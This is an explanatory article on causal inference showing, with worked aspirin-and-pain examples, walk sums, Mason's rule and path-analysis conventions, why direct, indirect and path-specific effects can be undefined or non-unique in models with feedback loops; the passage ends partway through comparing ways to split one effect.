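# Why mediated and path-specific effects become undefined or non-unique under feedback loops

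## Causal paths, direct and indirect effects, and feedback loops

A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's effect on an outcome that travels along chosen paths. Suppose a drug acts on a disease directly but also gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches affects the disease too. The drug then affects the disease by two paths, and a doctor may want to know how much of its benefit comes from each. The aspirin is a mediator, a variable that lies between cause and outcome, and mediation analysis separates the effects along the two paths.

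The standard definitions of mediated and path-specific effects assume that no variable influences itself, even through other variables. Many real systems violate this assumption. For example, the price of a good depends on demand, and demand depends on the price. A thermostat responds to a room's temperature and also changes it. In such systems, the total effect of a cause often has a single, computable value, but the effect along a particular path may be undefined or have several defensible values. This happens because one step in the standard definitions works only when there are no loops.

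### Equations, arrows and interventions

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors. Here is a small one with invented numbers. Let $X$ be a patient's dose of a drug, $M$ the amount of aspirin the patient takes in a day and $Y$ the patient's stomach pain, each measured as a departure from some ordinary level:

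$$M = X + U_M, \qquad Y = 0.5M + X + U_Y.$$

A higher dose causes headaches, which lead patients to take more aspirin, and both the drug and the aspirin irritate the stomach. $U_M$ and $U_Y$ stand for everything else that affects aspirin use and pain, respectively. They differ from patient to patient, and a probability distribution over them turns the equations into a model of a population. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect: $X \to M$, $M \to Y$ and $X \to Y$.

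Each equation belongs to the variable on its left. A node intervention, written $do(M = m)$, replaces the equation for $M$ with $M = m$ and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into $M$. Every other equation that has $M$ as an input then uses the value $m$. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, define interventions this way for models with and without loops.

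A counterfactual concerns one particular patient. $Y_x(u)$ is the value $Y$ would take in a patient with background factors $u$ if the dose were $x$. For a patient with $U_M = 2$ and $U_Y = 1$ whose dose is 0, the equations give aspirin $M = 2$ and pain $Y = 2$. Had the dose been 1, with the same background factors, aspirin would have been 3 and pain 3.5, so the drug's effect on this patient's pain is 1.5.

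### Why people ask about routes

Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) motivated the now standard definitions with cases in which the total effect is not the quantity of interest. In one case, the manufacturer of a drug that causes headaches is considering removing that side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still work. Removing the side effect disables one link, from drug to headache, and leaves every variable free to vary. Setting everyone's headaches to zero would be a different change, because people also get headaches for other reasons and take aspirin for them.

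In a hiring discrimination suit, the court asks whether the employer would have made the same decision about an applicant of a different sex or race with everything else the same. This question concerns the direct effect of sex or race, not the effect that sex may have on hiring through qualifications. A legislator might care about that indirect effect. If the law forbids employers to ask about gender, and nothing else reveals it, any remaining preference must run through qualifications, so the indirect effect predicts what will remain after the ban.

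Pearl also borrows an older example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes thrombosis more likely. The pill's total effect depends on how likely women in the population are to become pregnant. Its direct effect is closer to a stable fact of biology, so it carries over better from one population to another.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

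Each of Pearl's effects compares a new setting $x$ of the cause with a baseline value $x^*$. The last column of the table shows the formulas applied to the stomach-pain model, with the dose going from 0 to 1.

| Effect | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}]$ | 1.5 |
| Controlled direct, mediator at $m$ | $E[Y_{x,m}] - E[Y_{x^*,m}]$ | 1 |
| Natural direct | $E[Y_{x,M_{x^*}}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$ | 1 |
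| Natural indirect | $E[Y_{x^*,M_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$ | 0.5 |

A randomised trial of the drug measures the total effect. To measure the controlled direct effect, the experimenter also gives every patient the same amount of aspirin, $m$. The natural direct effect instead keeps each patient's aspirin at the amount they would have taken under the baseline dose. The natural indirect effect keeps the dose at baseline and changes only the aspirin, to the amount the patient would have taken under the new dose. The natural indirect effect has no controlled counterpart, because holding a variable fixed cannot block the direct arrow from $X$ to $Y$.

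The expression $Y_{x,M_{x^*}}$ is a nested counterfactual: the value the outcome would take if the cause were $x$ while the mediator took the value it would have had under $x^*$. For the patient above, $M_0$ is 2, so $Y_{1,M_0}$ is $0.5 \times 2 + 1 + 1 = 3$, one more than the 2 the patient actually suffers. No ordinary trial can observe this quantity directly, since it combines one patient's behaviour under two doses, but Pearl gives conditions for estimating its average from data. This estimation problem arises even in models without loops. Loops add a more basic problem, because the quantity itself may not be well defined.

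In the stomach-pain model the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. This holds in linear models but not in general. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and whom the drug helps only when aspirin is present. Code everything as 0 or 1, so that $M = X$ and $Y = XM$. The total effect of treatment is 1. The natural direct effect is 0, because under the baseline this patient takes no aspirin and the drug does nothing. The natural indirect effect is also 0, because aspirin without the drug does nothing. What Pearl proves to hold in every case is

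$$TE(x, x^*) = NDE(x, x^*) - NIE(x^*, x),$$

where the last term is the indirect effect of the reverse change, from $x$ back to $x^*$. In the example that reverse effect is −1, and 0 − (−1) = 1. In a linear model reversing the change only flips the sign, and the formula reduces to plain addition. So a gap between the total and the sum of its parts is no sign of feedback. Any interaction between drug and mediator can produce one.

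### Effects along chosen arrows

Larger graphs have more than two routes, and Pearl's Definition 8 covers any selection of them:

1. Choose a set of arrows, $g$, that makes up the routes of interest.
2. Work out, in the original model, the value each variable would take under $x^*$.
3. Rewrite every equation. An input that arrives along an arrow in $g$ stays as it was. An input that arrives along any other arrow becomes a constant, its value from step 2.
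4. In the rewritten model, compute the total effect of moving the cause from $x^*$ to $x$.

In symbols, step 3 replaces each function $f_i(pa_i, u)$, where $pa_i$ stands for the direct causes of variable $i$, with

$$f_i^*(pa_i, u; g) = f_i\big(pa_i(g),\, pa_i^*(\bar g),\, u\big).$$

Here $pa_i(g)$ are the causes linked to $i$ by chosen arrows, and $pa_i^*(\bar g)$ are the baseline values of the rest.

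Pearl's own illustration has a cause $X$ and two mediators, $Z$ and $W$. The cause acts on both mediators, $Z$ also acts on $W$, and both mediators act on $Y$. Let $f_Z$, $f_W$ and $f_Y$ be the functions that give each variable from its direct causes and its own background factor. The route of interest is $X \to Z \to W \to Y$. Holding $Z$ or $W$ constant would be no use, since both have to move if anything is to travel along that route. The definition puts $x^*$ for $X$ in the equation for $W$, and the baseline value $z^*$ for $Z$ in the equation for $Y$. The effect is then

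$$f_Y\big(z^*, f_W(f_Z(x, U_Z), x^*, U_W), U_Y\big) - Y_{x^*}.$$

For example, suppose the equations are $Z = X$, $W = Z + X$ and $Y = Z + W$, with no background factors. Raising $X$ from 0 to 1 then raises $Y$ by 3. In the rewritten model, $Z$ becomes 1, $W$ becomes 1 + 0 and $Y$ becomes 0 + 1, so the chosen route, $X \to Z \to W \to Y$, carries 1 of the 3. The routes $X \to Z \to Y$ and $X \to W \to Y$ carry 1 each.

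This calculation uses the new value of $Z$ in the equation for $W$ and the old value in the equation for $Y$, which no node intervention can do. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, call the operation an edge intervention. It puts a fixed value of a cause into the equation for one effect, while other equations use the cause's actual value. Their example of how one might carry it out is a nicotine-free cigarette. If smoking damages the heart only through nicotine, such a cigarette removes smoking's effect on the heart and leaves its other effects in place. The natural effects are simple cases of edge interventions. Using $x^*$ in the aspirin equation and $x$ in the pain equation gives $Y_{x,M_{x^*}}$, and swapping the two values gives $Y_{x^*,M_x}$.

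### Why the definitions work without loops

All these quantities rest on a rule that Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen call recursive substitution. To find the value of a variable under an intervention, take the assigned value for each input the intervention controls. For each remaining input, find the value it would have under the same intervention, by applying the same rule to it. For a node intervention that sets the variables $A$ to values $a$, this reads

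$$V(a) = V\big(a_{pa(V)},\, \{pa(V) \setminus A\}(a)\big).$$

In the stomach-pain model, $Y(x)$ is $Y(x, M(x))$, and $M(x)$ depends only on $x$ and the background factor $U_M$, so the rule stops after two steps. The rule stops in every finite graph without directed cycles, because each application moves one arrow upstream and can never return to a variable it has already left. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen note in passing that their definitions terminate because the graph has no directed cycles.

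Bongers and colleagues call a group of equations uniquely solvable if it has exactly one solution for every value of its outside inputs, apart from background values of probability zero. They show that every group of equations in a model without loops has this property. Pearl's rewriting preserves it, because turning inputs into constants only removes arrows. Whichever arrows one chooses, the rewritten model still has no loops, so each patient gets one value for the effect.

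If an arrow also runs from $Y$ back to $M$, finding $Y(x)$ requires $M(x)$ and finding $M(x)$ requires $Y(x)$, so the substitution never ends. The equations can still be solved simultaneously, but they may not have a unique solution. Bongers and colleagues give a model of two variables in which each is set equal to the other, so any shared value is a solution. Adding 1 to the right-hand side of one equation leaves the model with no solution.

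### What a loop usually stands for

A feedback loop, or cycle, is a chain of arrows that leads from a variable back to itself. In most models, it condenses a process that unfolds over time. For example, a loop between aspirin and pain can represent pain in the morning that leads to a tablet at noon, which leads to more pain in the evening. Bongers and colleagues note that the processes behind such systems are acyclic over time. Loops appear when a modeller approximates the process over time or describes only its equilibrium, a set of values that satisfies all the equations at once.

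The equilibrium reading is the more common one. Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, explain it with a room whose heating valve is controlled by a thermostat. To describe only the long run, one can replace the whole control loop with the room's heat balance, which gives the valve opening for any outside temperature and setpoint. The heat balance doesn't show whether the room ever reaches that equilibrium. If a digital thermostat is over-tuned, the valve opening alternates from one sample to the next, with growing swings around an unchanged equilibrium.

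Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2014), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, distinguish two ways to derive an equilibrium model. The first treats the equations as update rules, computing each value at time $t+1$ from the values at time $t$ and letting $t$ go to infinity. The second starts from differential equations and sets all rates of change to zero. Under the second approach, quite different dynamics can lead to the same structural equations, so a modeller cannot tell from those equations alone how the system moves.

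The other common source of loops is coarse measurement. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (2025) notes that variables which aggregate quantities from several moments, such as a day's aspirin and a day's pain, may stand in cyclic relations. *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models by Independent Components Analysis* (Lacerda, Spirtes and colleagues, 2012) restates an older, exact version of the idea, due to Fisher. In this version, each recorded value is an average over an observation period much longer than the lag with which the variables react to one another. As the lag shrinks towards zero, the averages obey simultaneous equations with the same coefficients as the underlying process, provided the feedback is not too strong.

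Researchers disagree somewhat about how far to trust such models. Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025), in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions*, consider them appropriate for studying equilibrium behaviour, or when data are collected more slowly than the fastest feedback acts. They list gene regulation, markets, hormones and predator–prey systems as examples. The predator–prey example needs care because, as Mooij and colleagues point out, the rabbit and wolf populations in the textbook model circle their equilibrium forever without settling there. Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, is stricter about physical systems in which influences take time to travel, treating a cycle drawn at one instant as an artifact of leaving time out, which a time-indexed model removes. Kalinin still accepts cyclic models as legitimate descriptions at a coarser level.

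### When the loop gets in the way

Some effects remain well defined despite a feedback loop. If the cause lies in the loop, intervening on it cuts the arrow that returns to it. In the rabbits-and-wolves model, a warden who holds the number of wolves constant by culling and restocking removes the influence of rabbits on wolves, leaving only the influence of wolves on rabbits. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) works through the linear case, in which $X$ depends on $Y$ and $Y = bX + U_Y$. Fixing $X$ discards the equation for $X$, so the effect of $X$ on $Y$ is $b$, as it would be without feedback. In observational data, however, the loop makes $X$ correlated with $U_Y$, so an ordinary regression of $Y$ on $X$ generally does not recover $b$.

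Mediation is harder, because the cause typically stands outside the loop while the mediator and the outcome are both in it. Changing the cause then leaves the loop running. To get such a case, suppose that the patients also take aspirin for their stomach pain, which the aspirin makes worse. The model becomes

$$M = aX + cY + U_M, \qquad Y = bM + dX + U_Y,$$

with $a = d = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$. Only the term $cY$ is new. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

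$$M = (a + cd)X + bcM + U_M + cU_Y,$$

and collecting the terms in $M$,

$$M = \frac{(a + cd)X + U_M + cU_Y}{1 - bc}, \qquad Y = \frac{(ab + d)X + bU_M + U_Y}{1 - bc}.$$

The product $bc$ is the loop gain, here 0.4. Raising $X$ by 1 therefore raises $M$ by 1.8/0.6 = 3 and $Y$ by 1.5/0.6 = 2.5. Pain rises by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 through the aspirin and by 1 directly from the drug, while aspirin rises by 1 from the drug and by 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 from the pain. Without the return arrow, $Y$ would have risen by only 1.5.

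This equilibrium is unique whenever $bc$ differs from 1, but step-by-step updating brings the patient to it only if the loop gain lies strictly between −1 and 1, as Ni shows for a loop of two variables. A gain of 0.4 meets that condition. If $M$ and $Y$ start at 0 and $X$ goes up by 1, the successive values of $Y$ are 1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.26, approaching 2.5. If someone fixes $M$, the loop no longer operates, so each unit of aspirin adds 0.5 to the pain however large $c$ is.

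The total effect of $X$ on $Y$ is thus unambiguously 2.5. How much of it passes through $M$ is harder to define, for three reasons. First, there are infinitely many routes from $X$ to $Y$, because a route can go round the loop any number of times. Second, nested counterfactuals, which recursive substitution determines uniquely in acyclic models, can have no value or several. Third, an edge intervention, which holds the signal on a single arrow fixed, can leave a system with no equilibrium, even if it had exactly one before.

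## Infinitely many routes through a loop

A walk is a route along arrows that may visit a variable more than once, and a simple path is a route that visits no variable twice. The aspirin example has only two simple paths from dose ($X$) to pain ($Y$), $X \to Y$ and $X \to M \to Y$, but infinitely many walks. In a graph without loops, every walk is a simple path, so the distinction is unnecessary.

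Writers define "path" differently. *Feedback Theory I. Some Properties of Signal Flow Graphs* (Mason, 1953), an engineering report that draws electronic circuits as networks of arrows, uses "open path" for a simple path and "path" for any walk. Mason compares the arrows to one-way streets, where a lost driver can go down a street in a loop any number of times but down any other street only once. *Directed Cyclic Graphical Representations of Feedback Models* (Spirtes, 2013) lets a directed path return to a variable but not reuse an arrow. This definition adds only $X \to Y \to M \to Y$ to the two simple paths.

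The choice matters because in a linear model each walk carries a definite amount. Every arrow multiplies the change that passes along it by a coefficient, so a walk contributes the product of its coefficients. With $a = d = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, there is exactly one walk of each length:

| Walk from $X$ to $Y$ | Product | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| $X \to Y$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X \to M \to Y$ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
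| $X \to Y \to M \to Y$ | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| $X \to M \to Y \to M \to Y$ | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| $X \to Y \to M \to Y \to M \to Y$ | 0.16 | 2.26 |

The running sums approach 2.5, the total effect found by solving the equations. They also match the successive values of $Y$ when the patient's aspirin and pain adjust step by step. After five steps, for example, $Y$ includes the contributions of all walks of up to five arrows. The two simple paths account for 1.5 of the total effect, and the remaining 1 comes from walks that go round the loop at least once.

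### The matrix behind the sum

The general result for linear models takes a few lines of algebra. Let $V$ be the column of all variables and $U$ the column of their background factors. Let $B$ be the matrix whose entry $B_{ij}$ is the coefficient of variable $j$ in the equation for variable $i$, with a zero where there is no arrow. A cause outside the loop, like $X$, has the trivial equation $X = U_X$. The whole model is then

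$$V = BV + U, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = (I - B)^{-1}U,$$

provided that the inverse exists. For the aspirin model, with the variables in the order $X$, $M$, $Y$,

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0.8 \\ 1 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - B)^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 1.67 & 1.33 \\ 2.5 & 0.83 & 1.67 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column contains the total effects of the dose: 3 on aspirin and 2.5 on pain.

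Walks enter through the powers of $B$. The entry of $B^2$ in row $Y$ and column $X$ adds up, over every possible stop in between, the coefficient from $X$ to the stop times the coefficient from the stop to $Y$. It is therefore the sum of the products of all walks of length two. In the same way, $B^k$ collects the walks of length $k$. Multiplying out gives

$$(I - B)(I + B + B^2 + \dots + B^n) = I - B^{n+1}.$$

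If $B^{n+1}$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, the sum of the powers converges to $(I - B)^{-1}$, and each total effect is the sum of all the walks from cause to outcome. This happens exactly when the spectral radius of $B$, its largest absolute eigenvalue, is below 1. In the aspirin model the eigenvalues are 0 and $\pm\sqrt{bc}$, so the spectral radius is about 0.63. For this model, the condition is that the loop gain $bc$ lies strictly between −1 and 1.

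The middle column of the inverse gives the response to one extra unit of the background factor $U_M$, which raises aspirin use while leaving the loop intact. Aspirin rises by 1.67 and pain by 0.83. Path analysts have often reported 0.83 as the total effect of $M$ on $Y$, but fixing aspirin one unit higher raises pain by only 0.5, because the loop no longer operates. Dividing a variable's column by that column's diagonal entry gives the effect of fixing the variable one unit higher, which here is 0.83/1.67 = 0.5. For a cause outside every loop, the diagonal entry is 1, so the two effects are equal.

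### Loops whose walks have no sum

The inverse can exist when the sum of the powers does not. In the aspirin model, different values of $b$ and $c$ give four different outcomes:

| $b$ | $c$ | Loop gain | Running sums of the walks | Total effect from the equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.1, 2.26, … | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1, 3, 4.6, 7.8, 10.36, … | −5 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1 | 1, 2.25, 3.25, 4.5, 5.5, … | none |
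| 0.5 | −2 | −1 | 1, 1.5, 0.5, 0, 1, … | 0.75 |

The second row looks paradoxical. Every coefficient is positive, so every walk has a positive product, and yet the equations put the effect of one more unit of the drug at −5. Substituting the aspirin equation into the pain equation shows where the minus sign comes from:

$$Y = 3X + 1.6Y.$$

With $X = 1$, no positive $Y$ can satisfy this, because the right-hand side is always larger than the left. The only solution is −5, since −8 + 3 = −5, but step-by-step adjustment moves $Y$ away from it. A patient at −4.9 goes to −4.84, and one at −5.1 goes to −5.16. A patient who starts at 0 gets steadily worse, with $Y$ growing without limit as the running sums do. So although −5 solves the equations, it is a poor forecast of what the drug would do to anyone.

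Mason met the same situation with a loop of gain $g$ from a variable to itself. A signal can pass straight through, go round once, go round twice, and so on, which gives

$$1 + g + g^2 + g^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - g}.$$

The series converges only if $g$ lies between −1 and 1. Mason keeps the formula $1/(1-g)$ for every other value except $g = 1$, appealing to analytic continuation, which extends a formula beyond the range where its series converges. The algebra is sound because $1/(1-g)$ follows directly from the equation $x = gx + \text{input}$, without a series. But outside that range, the formula no longer describes a signal that accumulates over successive trips. Mason's report leaves questions of stability to later work.

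At a loop gain of exactly 1, there is nothing to continue to. With $b = 1.25$ and $c = 0.8$, the terms in $M$ cancel, leaving

$$0 = 1.8X + U_M + 0.8U_Y.$$

If the right-hand side is not zero, the model has no solution. If it is zero, every amount of aspirin, paired with the matching level of pain, is a solution. A patient with $X$, $U_M$ and $U_Y$ all at zero therefore has infinitely many equilibria, and the same patient with $X = 1$ has none. Near a loop gain of 1, the total effect is very large, and its sign changes as the gain crosses 1. With $c$ kept at 0.8 and $b$ chosen to set the loop gain, a gain of 0.99 gives a total effect of about 224, while a gain of 1.01 gives about −226. An analyst whose coefficient estimates are even slightly off in this range can't tell which sign is correct.

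For the last row, suppose instead that pain makes patients cut back on aspirin, by two units for each unit of pain. The running sums then repeat the cycle 1, 1.5, 0.5, 0 forever. The equations still have a unique solution, 0.75, which is also the average over one cycle. Aspirin and pain would spiral in to this equilibrium if each moved only halfway to its new value at every step. For this loop of two variables, small enough steps lead to the equilibrium at any negative loop gain, but no step size does so when the loop gain is above 1. A divergent sum of walks is therefore weak evidence about whether a system can reach its equilibrium, though it does show that the total effect is not a sum of contributions from routes.

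### Summing only some of the walks

A path-specific question asks for part of the sum, and a part can fail to exist when the whole does not. Suppose now that the drug acts on pain only directly and that patients in pain take both aspirin, which makes the pain worse, and an antacid, $A$, which relieves it. With the background factors left out,

$$M = 0.8Y, \qquad A = Y, \qquad Y = X + 1.5M - 0.9A.$$

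The loop through aspirin has a gain of 1.2 and the loop through the antacid has a gain of −0.9. A walk from $X$ to $Y$ arrives at $Y$ and then makes any number of trips round either loop. The products of the walks with one trip add up to 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. Those with two trips have products 1.44, −1.08, −1.08 and 0.81, which add up to 0.09. Summed by length, the walks give 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + …, or about 1.43, which is also the solution of the equations. The spectral radius of $B$ is about 0.55, well below 1, so the total effect passes the ordinary test.

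Summing walks gives no finite value for the part of the 1.43 that doesn't run through the antacid. The walks that avoid the antacid have products 1, 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and so on, and their sum is infinite. The total was finite only because, at each length, the walks through the antacid cancelled most of the growth in the others.

Absolute convergence prevents this. Let $|B|$ be the matrix $B$ with every coefficient replaced by its absolute value. If the spectral radius of $|B|$ is below 1, the absolute values of the walk products between any two variables have a finite sum. Every subset of the walks then has a finite sum too, and the order of addition makes no difference. Conversely, if the absolute values add up to infinity, then the walks with positive products or those with negative products form a subset with no finite sum. In the antacid model, the spectral radius of $|B|$ is about 1.45.

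Weaker coefficients can give the same total effect and pass the stronger test. If the aspirin loop has a gain of 0.6 and the antacid loop −0.3, the net gain is again 0.3 and the total effect again about 1.43. But now the walks that avoid the antacid add up to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, and those that use it at least once add up to about −1.07. Someone who observed only the drug's total effect on pain could not tell which of the two models allows this split.

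With a single loop, the ordinary and stronger conditions are equivalent because neither depends on the sign of the gain. They are also equivalent when no coefficient is negative, because $B$ and $|B|$ are then the same matrix. They can differ only where loops overlap and their contributions cancel.

Malioutov, Johnson and Willsky (2006), in *Walk-Sums and Belief Propagation in Gaussian Graphical Models*, worked out this distinction for Gaussian graphical models, which describe jointly normal variables by an undirected graph. Each edge carries a partial correlation, which is the correlation between two variables given all the others. If $R$ is the matrix of these partial correlations and the variables are suitably scaled, the covariance matrix is $(I - R)^{-1}$. The covariance of two variables is a sum over the walks between them, when that sum exists. Malioutov and colleagues call a model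 walk-summable if the sum has the same value in every order, and prove that this happens exactly when the spectral radius of $|R|$ is below 1.

One of their examples has four variables in a ring with one extra edge across it. All five edges have strength $r$, and one is negative. The model is a valid probability distribution for $r$ up to 0.5 but is walk-summable only up to about 0.39. At $r = 0.4$, the walks still have a sum when added in order of length, but not in an arbitrary order. Another example, a ring of five variables with only negative edges, resembles the loop of gain −1. It is a valid distribution up to about 0.62, but the powers of $R$ stop converging at 0.5. Between these values, the covariances exist but the walks have no sum, even when added in order of length.

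These results concern covariances in undirected graphs, not causal effects. The link between absolute convergence and the spectral radius of the absolute matrix also holds for $B$, because that argument needs only non-negative entries. The paper's other test, whether $I - |R|$ is positive definite, depends on the symmetry of $R$. A matrix of causal coefficients is generally not symmetric, since the effect of aspirin on pain need not equal the effect of pain on aspirin.

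Malioutov and colleagues also used sums over some of the walks to explain the errors of loopy belief propagation, a fast approximate algorithm for such models. When the algorithm converges, it finds the correct means but generally gets the variances wrong, because it includes every walk needed for the means but only some of those needed for the variances. In a walk-summable model this partial sum has a definite value, so we know exactly what the algorithm computes and what it leaves out.

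A linear causal model that meets the condition still meets it after an edge intervention, because removing arrows cannot increase the spectral radius of $|B|$. But absolute convergence does not determine which walks belong to the "direct" effect and which to the "indirect" one, and analysts have grouped them in competing ways.

### Mason's rule and the path analysts

Engineers wanted total effects without infinite sums. Mason's 1953 report gives a shortcut for graphs in which the loops do not overlap: take each simple path from source to outcome, divide its product by $1 - g$ for every loop that it touches, and add up the results. In the original aspirin model both simple paths touch the loop, so the total effect is 1/0.6 + 0.5/0.6 = 2.5. The general formula, now known as Mason's rule, appeared in a 1956 sequel, Mason's *Feedback theory*:

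$$G = \frac{\sum_k P_k \Delta_k}{\Delta}.$$

Here $P_k$ is the product along the $k$-th simple path. $\Delta$ equals 1, minus the sum of all loop gains, plus the products of gains for every pair of loops that share no variable, minus the products for every such triple, and so on. $\Delta$ is also the determinant of $I - B$. $\Delta_k$ is the same expression computed with only the loops that path $k$ does not touch.

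The role of $\Delta_k$ is easiest to see where a path misses a loop. Suppose that pain no longer affects aspirin use, but that aspirin itself brings on headaches, which lead to more aspirin, in a loop of gain 0.4. The direct arrow from drug to pain doesn't touch this loop, so its $\Delta_k$ is 0.6. The path through aspirin does, so its $\Delta_k$ is 1. The rule gives

$$G = \frac{1 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 1}{0.6} \approx 1.83.$$

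The direct arrow contributes its plain coefficient, 1, and the path through aspirin contributes 0.83 rather than 0.5.

Mason's rule replaces infinitely many walks with a finite list of simple paths and loops, and it works whenever $\Delta$ is not zero. When the walks converge absolutely, each term of the rule is the sum of a specific group of walks. Otherwise, the terms may not be interpretable as such sums. In the example with a total effect of −5, the direct arrow has a coefficient of 1, but its term in the rule is 1/(1 − 1.6), or about −1.67.

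Path analysis in biology and the social sciences developed its treatment of loops separately. Sewall Wright, the geneticist who introduced path diagrams, extended the method to reciprocal interaction in 1960. By the mid-1970s sociologists had a general procedure for splitting total effects in models without loops. Fox's *Effect Analysis in Structural Equation Models* (1980) extended the matrix methods to models with loops and included a computer program for the calculations. Bentler and Freeman's *Tests for stability in linear structural equation systems* (1983) supplied the eigenvalue test that became standard, and Kenneth Bollen cited it in a 1987 treatment of total, direct and indirect effects. SAS's statistical software manual still uses the test. Its page *Total, Direct, and Indirect Effects* restricts the formulas for total effects in models with loops to cases where every eigenvalue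 of $B$ has an absolute value below 1.

The path analysts thus reject some total effects that Mason's algebra accepts, including the −5 and the 0.75 above. Their caution is reasonable because they treat the coefficient on an arrow as the direct effect and everything else as indirect, which makes the indirect effect a sum over longer walks that must converge. But this condition is too strict as a test of whether the total effect makes sense, since it rules out the 0.75, which a gradually adjusting system would reach. It is also too lenient for questions about particular routes, because it applies to $B$ and not to $|B|$. The antacid model with gains of 1.2 and −0.9 passes the test, although the walks that avoid the antacid have no sum.

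Some analysts avoid infinite sums by ordering the variables by time. For example, *Optimal testing in linear models with implications for causal inference* (Romanescu, 2026) tests whether indirect effects flow between the variables of a feedback loop at specific time lags. In a strict time order, no route can return to its starting point, so the number of routes is finite.

### Why nonlinear models have no path products

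A walk has a product only because a linear arrow multiplies every change by the same number. In a nonlinear model, the effect of a change along one arrow depends on where the variable started and often on the other inputs to the same equation. Take a simpler antacid model with no aspirin, in which relief grows with the cube of the amount taken:

$$A = Y, \qquad Y = X - A^3.$$

Combining the equations gives $Y + Y^3 = X$, which has exactly one solution for every dose. Raising $X$ from 0 to 2 raises $Y$ from 0 to 1. Assigning a product to the walk $X \to Y \to A \to Y$ requires a coefficient for the arrow from $A$ to $Y$, but the slope of $-A^3$ is 0 at the old equilibrium and −3 at the new one. With a slope of 0, the loop contributes nothing and the predicted change in pain is 2. With a slope of −3, the predicted change is 1/(1 + 3) for each unit of the drug, or 0.5 in all. The true change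 is 1, and there is no reason to prefer either slope as the coefficient.

The difficulty disappears for very small changes. Near an equilibrium, one can replace each function by its slope there, form the matrix $B$ from the slopes, and use $(I - B)^{-1}$ as before. Mason does this in his examples when he represents vacuum-tube amplifiers by linear circuits valid for small changes in voltage. The result describes how a very small change shifts the equilibrium, and it differs from one equilibrium to another. It doesn't divide up the effect of moving a patient from no drug to a full dose.

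Another possible substitute is to let the model adjust step by step and record how much $Y$ changes at each step. If the process settles, the changes add up to the total effect. But the change at a single step can combine effects from several routes. When two inputs interact, as in Pearl's example of a drug that works only in the presence of aspirin, there is no natural way to divide their combined effect between them.

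Loops make even yes-or-no conclusions drawn from routes less reliable. Analysts of causal graphs use a test called d-separation to infer that two variables are statistically independent when every route between them is blocked in a certain sense. Spirtes proves that the test remains valid for linear models with loops if the background factors are independent of one another. In nonlinear models with loops, two variables can be dependent even when the test implies that they are independent.

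For nonlinear graphs, Mason's theory provides a count rather than a sum. This count, called the index, is the smallest number of variables one must cut to break every loop. Substitution eliminates the other intermediate variables and leaves that number of equations to solve simultaneously. The aspirin model has an index of 1, because cutting either $M$ or $Y$ breaks its only loop. It therefore reduces to a single equation of the form $Y = F(X, Y)$, whatever the shape of its functions.

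Pearl's definitions do not require path products, because they work by substituting values into functions of any form. In a nonlinear model with feedback, an effect along chosen arrows must be defined by such substitutions, and it exists only if the resulting equations have a solution.

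## Several ways to divide one effect into direct and indirect parts

In the original aspirin model, the arrows $X \to M$ and $X \to Y$ have coefficients $a = d = 1$, $M \to Y$ has $b = 0.5$ and the return arrow $Y \to M$ has $c = 0.8$. The equations have exactly one solution, and the total effect of the drug ($X$) on pain ($Y$) is 2.5. Even so, there are at least three reasonable ways to calculate how much of that effect runs through aspirin ($M$), and they give 1.5, 0.83 and 0.5.

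### Fixing the amount of aspirin

The first way uses Pearl's natural effects. With aspirin held at its baseline amount, only the pain equation is free to respond to the dose, and pain rises by $d$. For the indirect effect, the dose stays at baseline while aspirin rises by the full $(a + cd)/(1 - bc) = 3$, and each unit of aspirin adds $b$ to the pain. So

$$\text{direct} = d = 1, \qquad \text{indirect} = \frac{b(a + cd)}{1 - bc} = 1.5.$$

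This calculation classifies each walk from $X$ to $Y$ by its last arrow. Since no arrow leads back to $X$, the only walk that enters $Y$ from $X$ is $X \to Y$ itself, which counts as direct. Every other walk enters $Y$ from $M$ and counts as indirect, however many times it has gone round the loop.

The usual convention for structural equation models gives the same split. *Application of Mathematical Optimization Procedures to Intervention Effects in Structural Equation Models* (2011), for example, defines the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect. If the direct effect is the coefficient on the arrow, the indirect effect here is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5.

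### Switching the arrows that leave the drug

The alternative is to leave the aspirin alone and treat the two arrows out of $X$ separately, as in an edge intervention. Let $x_M$ be the dose that enters the aspirin equation and $x_Y$ the dose that enters the pain equation:

$$M = a x_M + cY + U_M, \qquad Y = bM + d x_Y + U_Y.$$

The loop keeps running, and solving for $Y$ gives

$$Y = \frac{ab\,x_M + d\,x_Y + bU_M + U_Y}{1 - bc}.$$

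Raising $x_Y$ alone from 0 to 1 gives the direct part, and raising $x_M$ alone gives the indirect part:

$$\text{direct} = \frac{d}{1 - bc} \approx 1.67, \qquad \text{indirect} = \frac{ab}{1 - bc} \approx 0.83.$$

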